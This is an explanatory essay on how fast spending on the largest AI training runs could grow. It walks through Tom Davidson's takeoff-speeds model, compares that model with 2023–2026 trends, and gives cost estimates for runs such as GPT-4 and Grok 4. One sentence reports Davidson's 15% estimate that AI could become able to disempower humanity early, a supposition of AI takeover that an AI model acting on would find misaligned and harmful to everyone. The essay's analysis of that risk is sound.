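# How far spending on the largest AI training runs could rise, and what limits it

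## What a training run costs and why its growth matters

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets those weights. Developers feed the model text, images or other data, and an algorithm compares its output with the right one and adjusts the weights, repeatedly, for weeks or months. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge, and the second, post-training, refines how it behaves, for instance by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the largest runs cost about $500 million in computing alone. That cost has multiplied every year for about a decade. How far and how fast it could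 keep rising matters most for the years in which AI might go from doing some of the economy's mental work to doing all of it.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do that many, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. As of mid-2026, the largest run recorded by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 24 times as many as GPT-4 took, or a bit more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

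"Compute" loosely means both the capacity to do such operations and the amount done. Since chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip whose peak is just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates a run's cost by dividing its FLOP by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rent. A run that uses 100,000 H100s for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, roughly the market rate Epoch AI used for 2024, it costs $480 million. If the chips average 30% of their peak speed, the run performs about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

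All of this describes the *final run*, which produces the released model. Before it, a laboratory uses a lot of compute on smaller experiments, on generating artificial data, and on models it never releases. Research compute includes all of these as well as the final run. Inference means running a trained model, for customers or inside the laboratory. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. A laboratory could therefore make its final run several times larger without acquiring more chips, by taking chips away from experiments or from customers, but this would slow its research or reduce its sales.

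### The crossing period

In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how quickly AI would advance once it could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. The crossing period is the time from that point until AI could readily automate every such task.

In this definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so part of a plumber's work counts. Davidson weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that the AI can perform the task and that there are enough chips to run enough copies to replace everyone now doing it.

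The 20% line is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson concedes. A single success such as automated driving might reach 5%, while at 50% AI could already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it paid for labour. AI at the start of the crossing period could therefore add something like a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year, if firms used it wherever it was profitable. But the 20% line describes what AI *could* do, and adoption may lag well behind. The share is also hard to measure, so the world could pass the line without anybody being sure of it.

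### What multiplies into a larger run

Davidson's best guess is that the crossing takes a ten-thousandfold increase in the "effective compute" of the largest training run. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, so a method that reaches the same result with half the FLOP doubles it. This gives the first of two identities:

> effective compute = algorithm efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

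Because the terms multiply, a tenfold rise in dollars, a doubling of what each dollar buys and a tripling of algorithm efficiency raise effective compute by a factor of 60. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49×. Their product is 5.2×, close to the 5× a year that Epoch measures for training compute directly, though the periods differ somewhat, so the match is partly luck. Algorithms have added perhaps another 3× a year, according to a separate Epoch estimate with a range of 2× to 6×. On these figures, dollars account for a bit under half of the growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude.

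The identity also shows how a forecast of compute differs from a forecast of spending. Forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that the compute in the largest runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. If chips kept improving at 1.49× a year for five years, they would account for a factor of about seven, and spending would need to rise about 17-fold to supply the rest.

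The second identity splits the dollars themselves:

> dollars spent on the largest run = world spending on AI compute × largest-run share

The largest-run share, the fraction of the world's AI compute that goes into the largest training run, is small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. A run on 100,000 of them would use 0.6% of that compute while it lasted, and less than 0.2% over a year if it lasted 100 days.

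Spending can therefore rise fast for a while, because a company can outbid other users for chips that already exist or are on order. The share of chips going to one training run can grow much faster than factories can expand. But that share will stop far short of 100%, since rivals and customers also want chips and the company needs some for experiments. Davidson supposed that, once investors grasp what AI is worth, the share would triple each year until it hit a cap, while world spending doubled every three years. Spending on the largest run would then grow about 3.8× a year until the share reached its cap, and 1.26× a year, the same rate as world spending, after that.

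Something like the first phase is already visible at the level of whole laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the total. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Three doublings would take it to $8 trillion, around 8% of current world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. That might happen during the crossing period, so the ceiling on world spending is less fixed than it looks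 from 2026.

### Three sums that are easy to confuse

Reports about AI spending quote figures from tens of millions of dollars to a trillion, often as if they measured the same thing.

The largest figures are for capital spending, which is money paid up front for chips, buildings and power equipment that last for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, put the 2026 total for the biggest American technology companies at roughly $670 billion, about 2% of US output, and the world total at almost $1 trillion.

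A laboratory's yearly compute bill is smaller, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it is mostly rent paid to the cloud companies that own the equipment. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. The bill covers both research and inference.

The amortised cost of one run is the smallest of these sums. It is the share of the equipment's up-front price assigned to that run, based on how long the run uses the equipment. Adding the sums together would count the same dollars two or three times, because the laboratory's rent repays the cloud company's capital spending over several years, and part of that rent pays for the run.

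A training run can cost far less than the data centre it uses. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Writing off the $38 billion evenly over five years gives a cost of $7.6 billion a year. A training run that uses the whole site for 100 days, or 27% of a year, therefore accounts for about $2.1 billion of the up-front cost and $0.25 billion of operating costs, a total of about $2.3 billion.

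Writing everything off evenly is crude because buildings outlast servers and tying up money has a cost. Epoch AI's fuller method accounts for both and puts the site's cost at $8.5 billion a year, including operating costs, or $2.3 billion for the hundred days. The two simplifications happen to cancel out. The assumed life of the servers matters more. The run costs about $3.6 billion if they last three years instead of five and $1.9 billion if they last seven, so two careful analysts can differ by nearly a factor of two over the same run.

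The up-front price in this example is 18 times the amount charged to the run. The ratio was similar for GPT-4. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that its hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the run's amortised hardware and energy cost $40 million. They consider the amortised cost the better guide to whether a model is profitable, and the acquisition cost the better guide to who can afford to train one.

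Both matter for the growth of spending. A developer that wanted a run with ten times the amortised cost of the $2.1 billion one could get part of the way by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms. Nine months on one site comes to $5.7 billion, so a $21 billion run would need nearly four such sites, which would cost about $140 billion to build. A hundredfold rise would take 36 or 37 sites and $1.4 trillion, more than the world's AI capital spending in 2026. The sites would be useful for other things before and after the run, so no single run has to pay for them, but somebody has to build them before the run can start.

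### How long a tenfold rise takes

If spending grows at a steady rate, the number of years it takes to rise tenfold is 1 divided by the base-ten logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A hundredfold rise takes twice as long.

| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Years to tenfold | Years to a hundredfold | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× (Epoch AI's current figure for training costs) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 43× |
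| 2.4× (Cottier and colleagues' trend from 2016) | 2.6 | 5.3 | 14× |
| 1.26× (Davidson's rate once the largest-run share stops rising) | 10 | 20 | 2× |

The median crossing period in Davidson's simulations is about three years, though there is a substantial chance that it lasts less than one year or more than ten. In three years, spending could rise tenfold at either of the two measured rates, but not a hundredfold. At the slowest rate it would only double, and nearly all the growth in effective compute would have to come from better chips and algorithms. How much spending can grow during the crossing therefore depends heavily on how much of the largest-run share is already used up when it begins. A developer with no room left to increase its share by then starts in the bottom row of the table.

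### Motives and limits

Profit is the plainest reason to spend more. If AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output, a $20 billion training run looks cheap to anyone who expects to capture even a small part of it. Governments also care about military strength and rivalry with other states. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment calls that lead fragile, citing electricity grid capacity and the difficulty of getting permits. Power is thus one limit, and the supply of chips is another. Funding may become the limit before either, since the leading laboratories plan infrastructure that costs far more than their profits and, Epoch AI notes, possibly more than they can raise themselves. Expansion also takes time. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a large order of chips takes about half a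 year, a data centre one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five, so that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds roughly a year of delay. Companies and governments could also choose to spend less than they can afford, by agreement or by law.

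## Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast of spending on the largest run

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold in six years, or roughly eightfold a year. Ryan Carey argued the same year that budgets could not sustain that rate for long. If chips improve by a third each year, spending has to rise about sixfold a year to keep compute growing eightfold. A $10 million run then becomes a $1 billion run in two and a half years and a $1 trillion run in less than six and a half. Growth has since slowed, but compute still increases about 5× a year.

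Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made a longer forecast in 2020. It is known as Bio Anchors because Cotra estimated the compute advanced AI would need from comparisons with brains and evolution. In this forecast, spending on the largest run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US output, about $200 billion, and then grows by only 3% a year.

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept much of Cotra's method but dropped the plateau in spending. He expected spending to grow faster once people saw what AI was worth, and to keep growing well past $200 billion.

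### Wake-up

Davidson believed that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. His full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that in 2022 the world spent perhaps $20 billion on AI chips, and the whole semiconductor industry took in $550 billion. He expected that governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies would at some point notice the gap between AI's potential value and current spending, and that investment would then rise about as fast as factories and engineers allowed. He called that point wake-up. It would come at the latest when AI was actually adding tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably earlier, when impressive demonstrations made the potential obvious.

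The simulation needs a definite trigger for wake-up, so Davidson set it at the point when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Those tasks are worth about $3 trillion a year, at roughly $0.5 trillion for each 1%. He was not firmly committed to 6%, and a footnote on Open Philanthropy's page gives 3% instead. With either trigger, wake-up comes before the crossing period.

### World spending and the largest-run share

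The *Takeoff speeds report* uses four precedents to estimate that, after wake-up, world spending on AI compute doubles about every three years. Its growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 22% multiplies a quantity by e^0.22, or about 1.25, in a year.

| Precedent | Growth rate | Davidson's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | Demand would be much higher after wake-up |
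| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | TSMC could hire experts away from rivals, which a whole industry can't |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | Ordinary factories could switch to munitions, but not to advanced chips |
| Time to build a chip factory (2–5 years), taken as the time to double their number | 14–35% | Doubling that quickly seems optimistic |

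Davidson gave the industry's revenue little weight. He drew ranges of 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25% from the other three, and the midpoints of these ranges average 22%. He would have been surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. He also looked at the market for AI chips, which was then growing at about 30%, but suspected that it was growing by displacing other chips, which can't go on indefinitely. He wrote that all of these numbers were "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

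In this part of the model, a dollar stands for a quantity of chips. Davidson assumed that factories, rather than buyers' willingness to pay, would limit the supply of chips, and he left out the higher prices that buyers would then bid.

The largest run's share of world spending on chips can grow faster than that spending itself. Between 2012 and 2018 the share grew at a rate of about 150%, or tenfold every 18 months. Davidson calculated this by subtracting 30 points for better chips and 30 for higher world spending from the 210% growth rate of training compute. He expected slower growth after wake-up, because spreading one computation over ever more chips is a hard engineering problem. He guessed that the share would grow tenfold every two years, though he could imagine a hundredfold rise in one year or a tenfold rise over four.

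The full report and Davidson's summary are both inconsistent about the annual growth that guess implies. Tenfold growth in two years is a little over 3× a year, or a continuous rate of about 110%. The full report gives that rate when it discusses the share, but uses 75% when it calculates the total. Davidson's summary gives "3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but a continuous rate of 72% is only 2.05× a year. The reasoning supports a tripling each year, but the calculation uses a doubling, which lowers the growth in spending on the largest run from about 3.8× a year to 2.6×.

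### Ceilings and feedback

The share stops rising when the largest run uses 10% of the world's annual compute capacity. A developer could reach this limit by using, for example, 30% of all chips for four months. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the largest run of mid-2022 was three to four orders of magnitude below the limit. Davidson expected the gap to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, because he thought spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold and the world's stock of compute only about fivefold.

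Davidson also caps world spending on compute at 10% of world output. Wages take about 60% of output, and if AI did the work of human brains, renting chips might take a similar share. He set the cap much lower to allow for other costs and for the chance that AI labour would earn less than human labour. The largest run can take at most a tenth of compute spending, so its ceiling is 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion, five times Cotra's plateau. In most simulations, AI reaches full automation before spending gets that high.

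These assumptions imply the following times for spending on the largest run to rise, counted from wake-up:

| Room left in the share | Growth of the share | Years to tenfold | Years to a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3× a year | 1.7 | 10 |
| Tenfold | 2.05× a year | 2.4 | 10 |
| A hundredfold | 3× a year | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| A hundredfold | 2.05× a year | 2.4 | 4.8 |

A tenfold rise is quick in every row, but a hundredfold rise is quick only if most of it can come from an increase in the share. If the share can rise only tenfold, world spending must also grow tenfold, which takes a decade.

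Faster economic growth could shorten the decade-long rise in spending. Davidson's model treats spending on the largest run as a fraction of world output, so raising output also raises spending. If automation lifted economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending would grow four percentage points faster. Davidson calculated that automating 20% of tasks would multiply output by 1.2 to 2, and automating half of them would multiply it by 2 to 8. The lower figures assume only that people move to the remaining tasks. The higher figures also include what very large numbers of AI workers could produce before the tasks still left to people limit output.

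The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates, however, that automation significantly affects chips and algorithms once AI has taken over around 25% of cognitive tasks, but significantly affects spending only at about 45%. Until then, a laboratory would need other sources of money.

### From eight years to three

Before running the simulation, Davidson worked through a toy case in which automation has no effect on progress. He assumed that the crossing takes four orders of magnitude of effective compute and that the largest run's share can still rise tenfold. At first, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, with roughly 0.3 from the rising share and 0.4 from more chips in the world, better chips and better algorithms. The share reaches its cap after a little over three years, when effective compute has risen by 2.3 orders. The remaining 1.7 orders, at 0.4 a year, take a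 bit more than four years. The total is about seven and a half years, which he rounded to eight.

Spending on the largest run rises more than 50-fold over those years, about 20-fold in the first three and less than threefold in the rest. If the share tripled each year instead of doubling, the initial speed would be nearly 0.9 orders of magnitude a year and the fast phase would end sooner. The crossing would still take seven and a half years, because the share can contribute only one of the four orders of magnitude at either rate.

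The share of chips going to the largest run matters more when the gap is small. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of two orders takes less than three years to close, and the rising share supplies almost half of the increase. If the gap is one order and the share has room to rise a hundredfold, the share could close the gap on its own. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a company or government agreeing to buy most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and training a model with a hundred times the compute of any before it. This would require no new factories or algorithms. Davidson noted that building larger runs early makes such a jump less likely, because it leaves less room for the share to rise. But larger runs might also bring wake-up forward, so he did not conclude that developers should hurry.

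Davidson's simulation adds bottlenecks that the toy case leaves out, which increase the time needed to cross the gap to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and economic growth then reduces it to five years. In 10,000 runs with randomly drawn assumptions, the median was about three years, partly because the typical gap in those runs was smaller, at 3.3 orders of magnitude.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, divide the expected progress by source, in orders of magnitude a year:

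| Source of growth in effective compute | Last decade | During the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Progress speeds up in the forecast even though growth in spending slows from about 3.2× a year (0.5 orders of magnitude) to 2× a year (0.3 orders). Spending growth slows because developers run into limits on their budgets and on the number of AI chips in the world, while progress speeds up because AI itself accelerates research on chips and algorithms. The median gap assumed in the slides is 3.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 2.7 years to cross at the forecast rate of progress. Spending on the largest run would rise about sixfold over that time.

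### The forecast against 2023 to 2026

Spending has grown faster than Davidson expected. His median guess for the largest run of 2030 was $4 billion, about 400 times the estimated $10 million cost of PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Steady growth from 2022 to 2030 would have put the largest run of 2026 at about $200 million. The largest runs already cost around $500 million, and if their cost grows 3.5× a year, they would pass $4 billion around the end of 2027. Different ways of costing a run could explain much of the gap in 2026, but not the difference in growth rates.

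The forecast for world spending missed by more. Davidson estimated the AI chip market at $20 billion in 2022, and simple extrapolation would have made it 15 times larger by 2030. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the economics of AI data centres, puts Nvidia's revenue alone at around $200 billion for 2025. Most of that came from AI chips, so the market grew roughly tenfold in three years. This is a continuous growth rate of about 77% a year, far above both his central 22% and the 40% that would have surprised him. He had also meant the 22% for the years after wake-up, when he expected investment to be most urgent.

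That doesn't show that factories can expand three times as fast as he thought. According to the same essay, Nvidia earned $100 billion with about 20% of TSMC's capacity, and in 2025 about $6 billion of TSMC's plant and equipment supported Nvidia's $200 billion of revenue. AI chips still had plenty of other production to displace, and they sold for many times what the factory equipment behind them cost. Davidson's 22% covered neither factor, because he deliberately left out prices and expected displacement to run out. His figure could still prove right once AI chips have taken most of the advanced capacity, but spending on the largest run would then be growing from a much higher base.

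If "wake-up" means that powerful people have grasped AI's potential and are investing accordingly, it has largely happened. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks the present AI construction among the largest peacetime industrial mobilisations in history. World capital spending on AI is almost $1 trillion, already about a tenth of Davidson's ceiling for spending on compute. Whether AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks is a separate question, and investors did not wait for proof of it. Davidson had said they might not wait, although in his simulation they do.

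It is harder to say whether the crossing period has begun, because the evidence for 2026 is indirect. In 2023 Davidson judged that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks, because its revenue was under $100 billion a year. By the same measure, the 20% line corresponds to $10 trillion a year. World output has not jumped by anything close to that amount, so firms are not yet using AI on that scale.

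In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate would rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, while the share it actually automated would take about ten years to rise from 20% to 95%. He also gave a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. Economic output could therefore look ordinary until well into the rise in capabilities.

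AI may have begun to cross the 20% line, but neither output nor investment shows that it has. The investment boom is weak evidence because spending at the 2026 level makes sense even for people who expect AI to stay far below that line. Suppose the assets bought with the world's $1 trillion of capital spending wear out over five years. To recover that money, investors need $200 billion a year, plus running costs and a profit. Davidson's yardstick assigns $200 billion to 0.4% of tasks. If investors spend $1 trillion every year, they eventually need about $1 trillion a year, or 2% of tasks.

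Because the boom started early, spending has less room to grow later. A hundredfold rise from $500 million is $50 billion, below both Cotra's plateau and Davidson's ceiling. But if the crossing begins three years from now and costs grow at 3.5× a year until then, the largest run will cost about $21 billion when it begins. A tenfold rise from that level would reach Cotra's plateau, and a hundredfold rise would be about twice Davidson's ceiling.

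### Criticisms and replies

The size of the gap is the model's weakest input. Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude is based partly on how much extra training compute separates a mediocre Go program from a champion, and on how intelligence varies with brain size. A detailed critique, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, objects that this is the wrong kind of evidence, because the gap that matters is between the easiest useful task for an AI and the hardest, and skill at one game is little guide to its size. The reviewer adds that several of the estimates are lower limits, so Davidson should have used the largest of them instead of an average.

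Davidson accepts that comparisons with brains ignore how uneven AI's abilities are, and he allows for a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude. This range makes the spending forecast very uncertain. In his slides, a gap of one order of magnitude takes six months to cross, and raising spending tenfold in that time would require an extraordinary purchase of chips. A gap of eight orders takes 16 years. World spending would grow about 40-fold over that period if it kept doubling every three years, and the rising share that goes to the largest run would add to that.

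The reviewer also complained that Davidson had not tested the model against the past, for instance by starting it in 2012 and seeing whether it reproduced the next ten years of AI. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution from 1750, but still thought it worth doing as a baseline to check against events. The record since 2023 shows that the spending assumptions were too low, but it doesn't test the link from effective compute to the share of tasks automated, which determines when the crossing starts and ends.

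The simulation also assumes that firms put AI to work as soon as it can do a task. Davidson partly defends this by noting that his definition of "readily" already limits the adjustment to a year, and by arguing that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, where regulators and wary customers matter less. He also lengthened his own estimates by about 30%. His defence is fair for chips and algorithms but weaker for spending, because the feedback from economic growth to larger training runs depends on ordinary firms across the economy, which are the slowest to change. If they take ten years to adopt AI, little of that money will arrive during a three-year crossing.

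Developers may also need larger runs less than the main results suggest. An AI model can often do better if it uses more computation on each problem. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimated that using more inference compute in this way could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. The reviewer thought the case was strong enough for Davidson's forecasting model to include this trade-off by default. If it works at that scale, a developer could cross the gap with a much smaller rise in spending on the largest run and spend the money on inference instead.

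The objection most relevant to spending is that the model leaves out whether a training run is profitable. It assumes that investment grows faster after wake-up, which Davidson calls "hacky". In reality, competition could pass most of AI's benefits on to customers, so companies might each be unable to raise $50 billion for a run even if everyone agreed that AI was worth trillions. The boom since 2023 shows that investors will put in money long before the returns arrive, but it doesn't show how long they will wait.

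## The cost of a single run, from GPT-4 to 2026

Laboratories rarely publish what a training run cost, so almost every figure is an outsider's estimate. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs in three ways, and their results for GPT-4 range from $40 million to nearly $200 million.

### Three bills for GPT-4

Their preferred method charges the run for the value its hardware lost during training. They assumed hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more for the same money. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million new. OpenAI reportedly trained the model in 2022, for about 100 days, on Nvidia A100 chips that had been on the market for two years. By then the hardware was worth roughly $420 million, and over 100 days it lost just under 9% of that, or $37 million. Electricity brings the total to about $40 million.

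On average, 44% of a bill like this is for the AI chips, 29% for the rest of the servers, 17% for the network that connects them and 9% for electricity. At those shares, GPT-4's $40 million splits into about $18 million for chips, $12 million for servers, $7 million for the network and $4 million for electricity.

A simpler method is to price the chip-hours at cloud rental rates. This gave costs twice as high on average, which would put GPT-4 at around $80 million. It probably overstates what developers pay, since most of them own their chips or negotiate private rates.

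The third method covers the model's whole development. Cottier and colleagues assumed that this takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, because of experiments and failed attempts, and on that basis estimated GPT-4's hardware cost at $90 million. They then added pay for the 284 people OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4. Under the study's middle assumptions, each person spent a fifth of their time on the model and earned $330,000 a year including shares, which comes to about $19 million for each year of development.

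Across GPT-4 and three other models, staff accounted for 29–49% of the full cost, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. At those shares, GPT-4 would have cost $140–190 million in total, including $40–90 million for staff. The allowance for experiments now looks low, because Denain and Wu attribute only 10% of OpenAI's research compute to final runs, although the other 90% also included basic research.

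### The trend, and a record that has stopped moving

Training costs have grown at nearly the same rate whether measured by amortised cost or rental cost. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that ranked among the ten largest at their release. They found that the amortised cost rose 2.4× a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×) and the rental cost rose 2.5×. If the cost grew 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. The growth rates at the two ends of the interval give about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

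Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 are higher, at 3.5× a year for cost and 5× for training compute. The compute figure covers only leading language models since 2020, a narrower group over a shorter period, which may explain part of the difference. Over five years, growth at 2.4× a year multiplies the cost by 80, while growth at 3.5× multiplies it by 525.

The most expensive training run with a public cost estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at $490 million, about 12 times GPT-4's. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4, so the highest known cost grew about 2.9× a year, a rate between the two trends. It has not risen since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive known run up to July 2026 and shows only a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If costs had kept growing 3.5×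 a year after Grok 4, the largest run would now cost about $2.8 billion.

Developers have enough chips for larger runs, so they have either made them without saying so or chosen not to make them. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, needs about 390,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed. By Epoch AI's median estimates, each of the five leading American laboratories had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

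Outsiders might not notice such a run. When a developer reveals nothing about its hardware or data, Epoch AI infers the training compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of five. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on the extra computation they do when answering.

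Cost estimates for the same run can be far apart, as with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. An estimate based on its test scores put its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $120 million on rented H100s running at 30% of peak speed. In a later article, Epoch AI used $200 million for the model's pre-training in a worked example, and said in a footnote that the cost was probably a little below Grok 4's.

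Even the Grok 4 figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI calculated the cost once from rental prices and once from depreciation and electricity, and got $490 million both times. But both calculations use the same guess of 246 million chip-hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI. Combined with the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that guess implies that the chips averaged 57% of their standard peak speed, nearly twice the more usual assumption of 30%. xAI may have used faster, lower-precision arithmetic, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

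### Putting ten times more money into one run

If a developer already has the chips and spends $5 billion on a run instead of $500 million, the $5 billion buys about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at present prices.

The developer would need more data. A common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, is to increase data and the number of weights in equal proportion, so a run with ten times the compute would use about 3.2 times as much of each. There seems to be enough text for that. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the indexed web had about 500 trillion.

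OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. *GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by the team that built the model, quotes one member saying they were now "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, also took data to be the main constraint the talk revealed. Both accounts can be true if much of the web isn't worth training on.

Chips also have to exchange results, which takes time. A model computes in layers, and each layer needs the previous one's output. The developer can adjust the weights only after a whole batch of data has gone through. A run is therefore a long series of steps that can't overlap, however many chips there are. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but past a certain size the extra data in each batch improves the model very little.

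A run spread over several data centres also has to send its updates between them. Epoch AI considered a pessimistic case with sites on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. Signals take about 0.11 seconds per update, which still allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The volume of data is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion weights, one update takes about five seconds through a single modern network switch, which caps the run at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is still six times as large as the $5 billion run, and developers can raise the cap by adding more switches.

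Training for longer would spread the cost over fewer chips, but only up to Epoch AI's limit of about nine months. The reasoning comes from Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, which weighs the extra training time from an early start against the better chips and algorithms that come with waiting. If progress makes an hour of training more productive at a continuous rate *g* per year, and the developer can't upgrade during the run, a run of *L* years yields an amount proportional to

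> L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. If chips improve 1.49× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, *g* is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months, close to Epoch AI's limit of nine. If AI sped up research during the crossing period until algorithms improved 10× a year, the best length would fall to a little over four months. Developers would then have to increase spending almost entirely by using more chips at once.

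Preparation may be the hardest part to speed up with money. According to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same talk, the project took about two years and included several trial runs to find problems before the final one. OpenAI couldn't get enough chips in one cluster, so it trained across several and changed the software that synchronized them. Early in the final run, the estimated time to completion was around two years, but it fell as engineers fixed a series of faults during training. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the next tenfold increase would need a system that tolerates failures without constant attention from staff. If every tenfold increase takes two years to prepare, a three-year period leaves time for one, or two if the preparations overlap.

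A larger model also costs more each time someone uses it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for its earlier GPT-4o, and was unsure whether to keep offering it to other companies. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI had managed to carry out the run, but the result gave it little reason to attempt a bigger one straight away.

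### How reinforcement learning changed what counts as a run

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. With the new techniques behind the reasoning models that appeared from September 2024, tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training.

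In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matched one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, more suitable problems and more time than it had while rivals were releasing strong models.

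The saving can't be repeated indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and tripling post-training from there doubles the compute of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier growth trend, perhaps only for a while, and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

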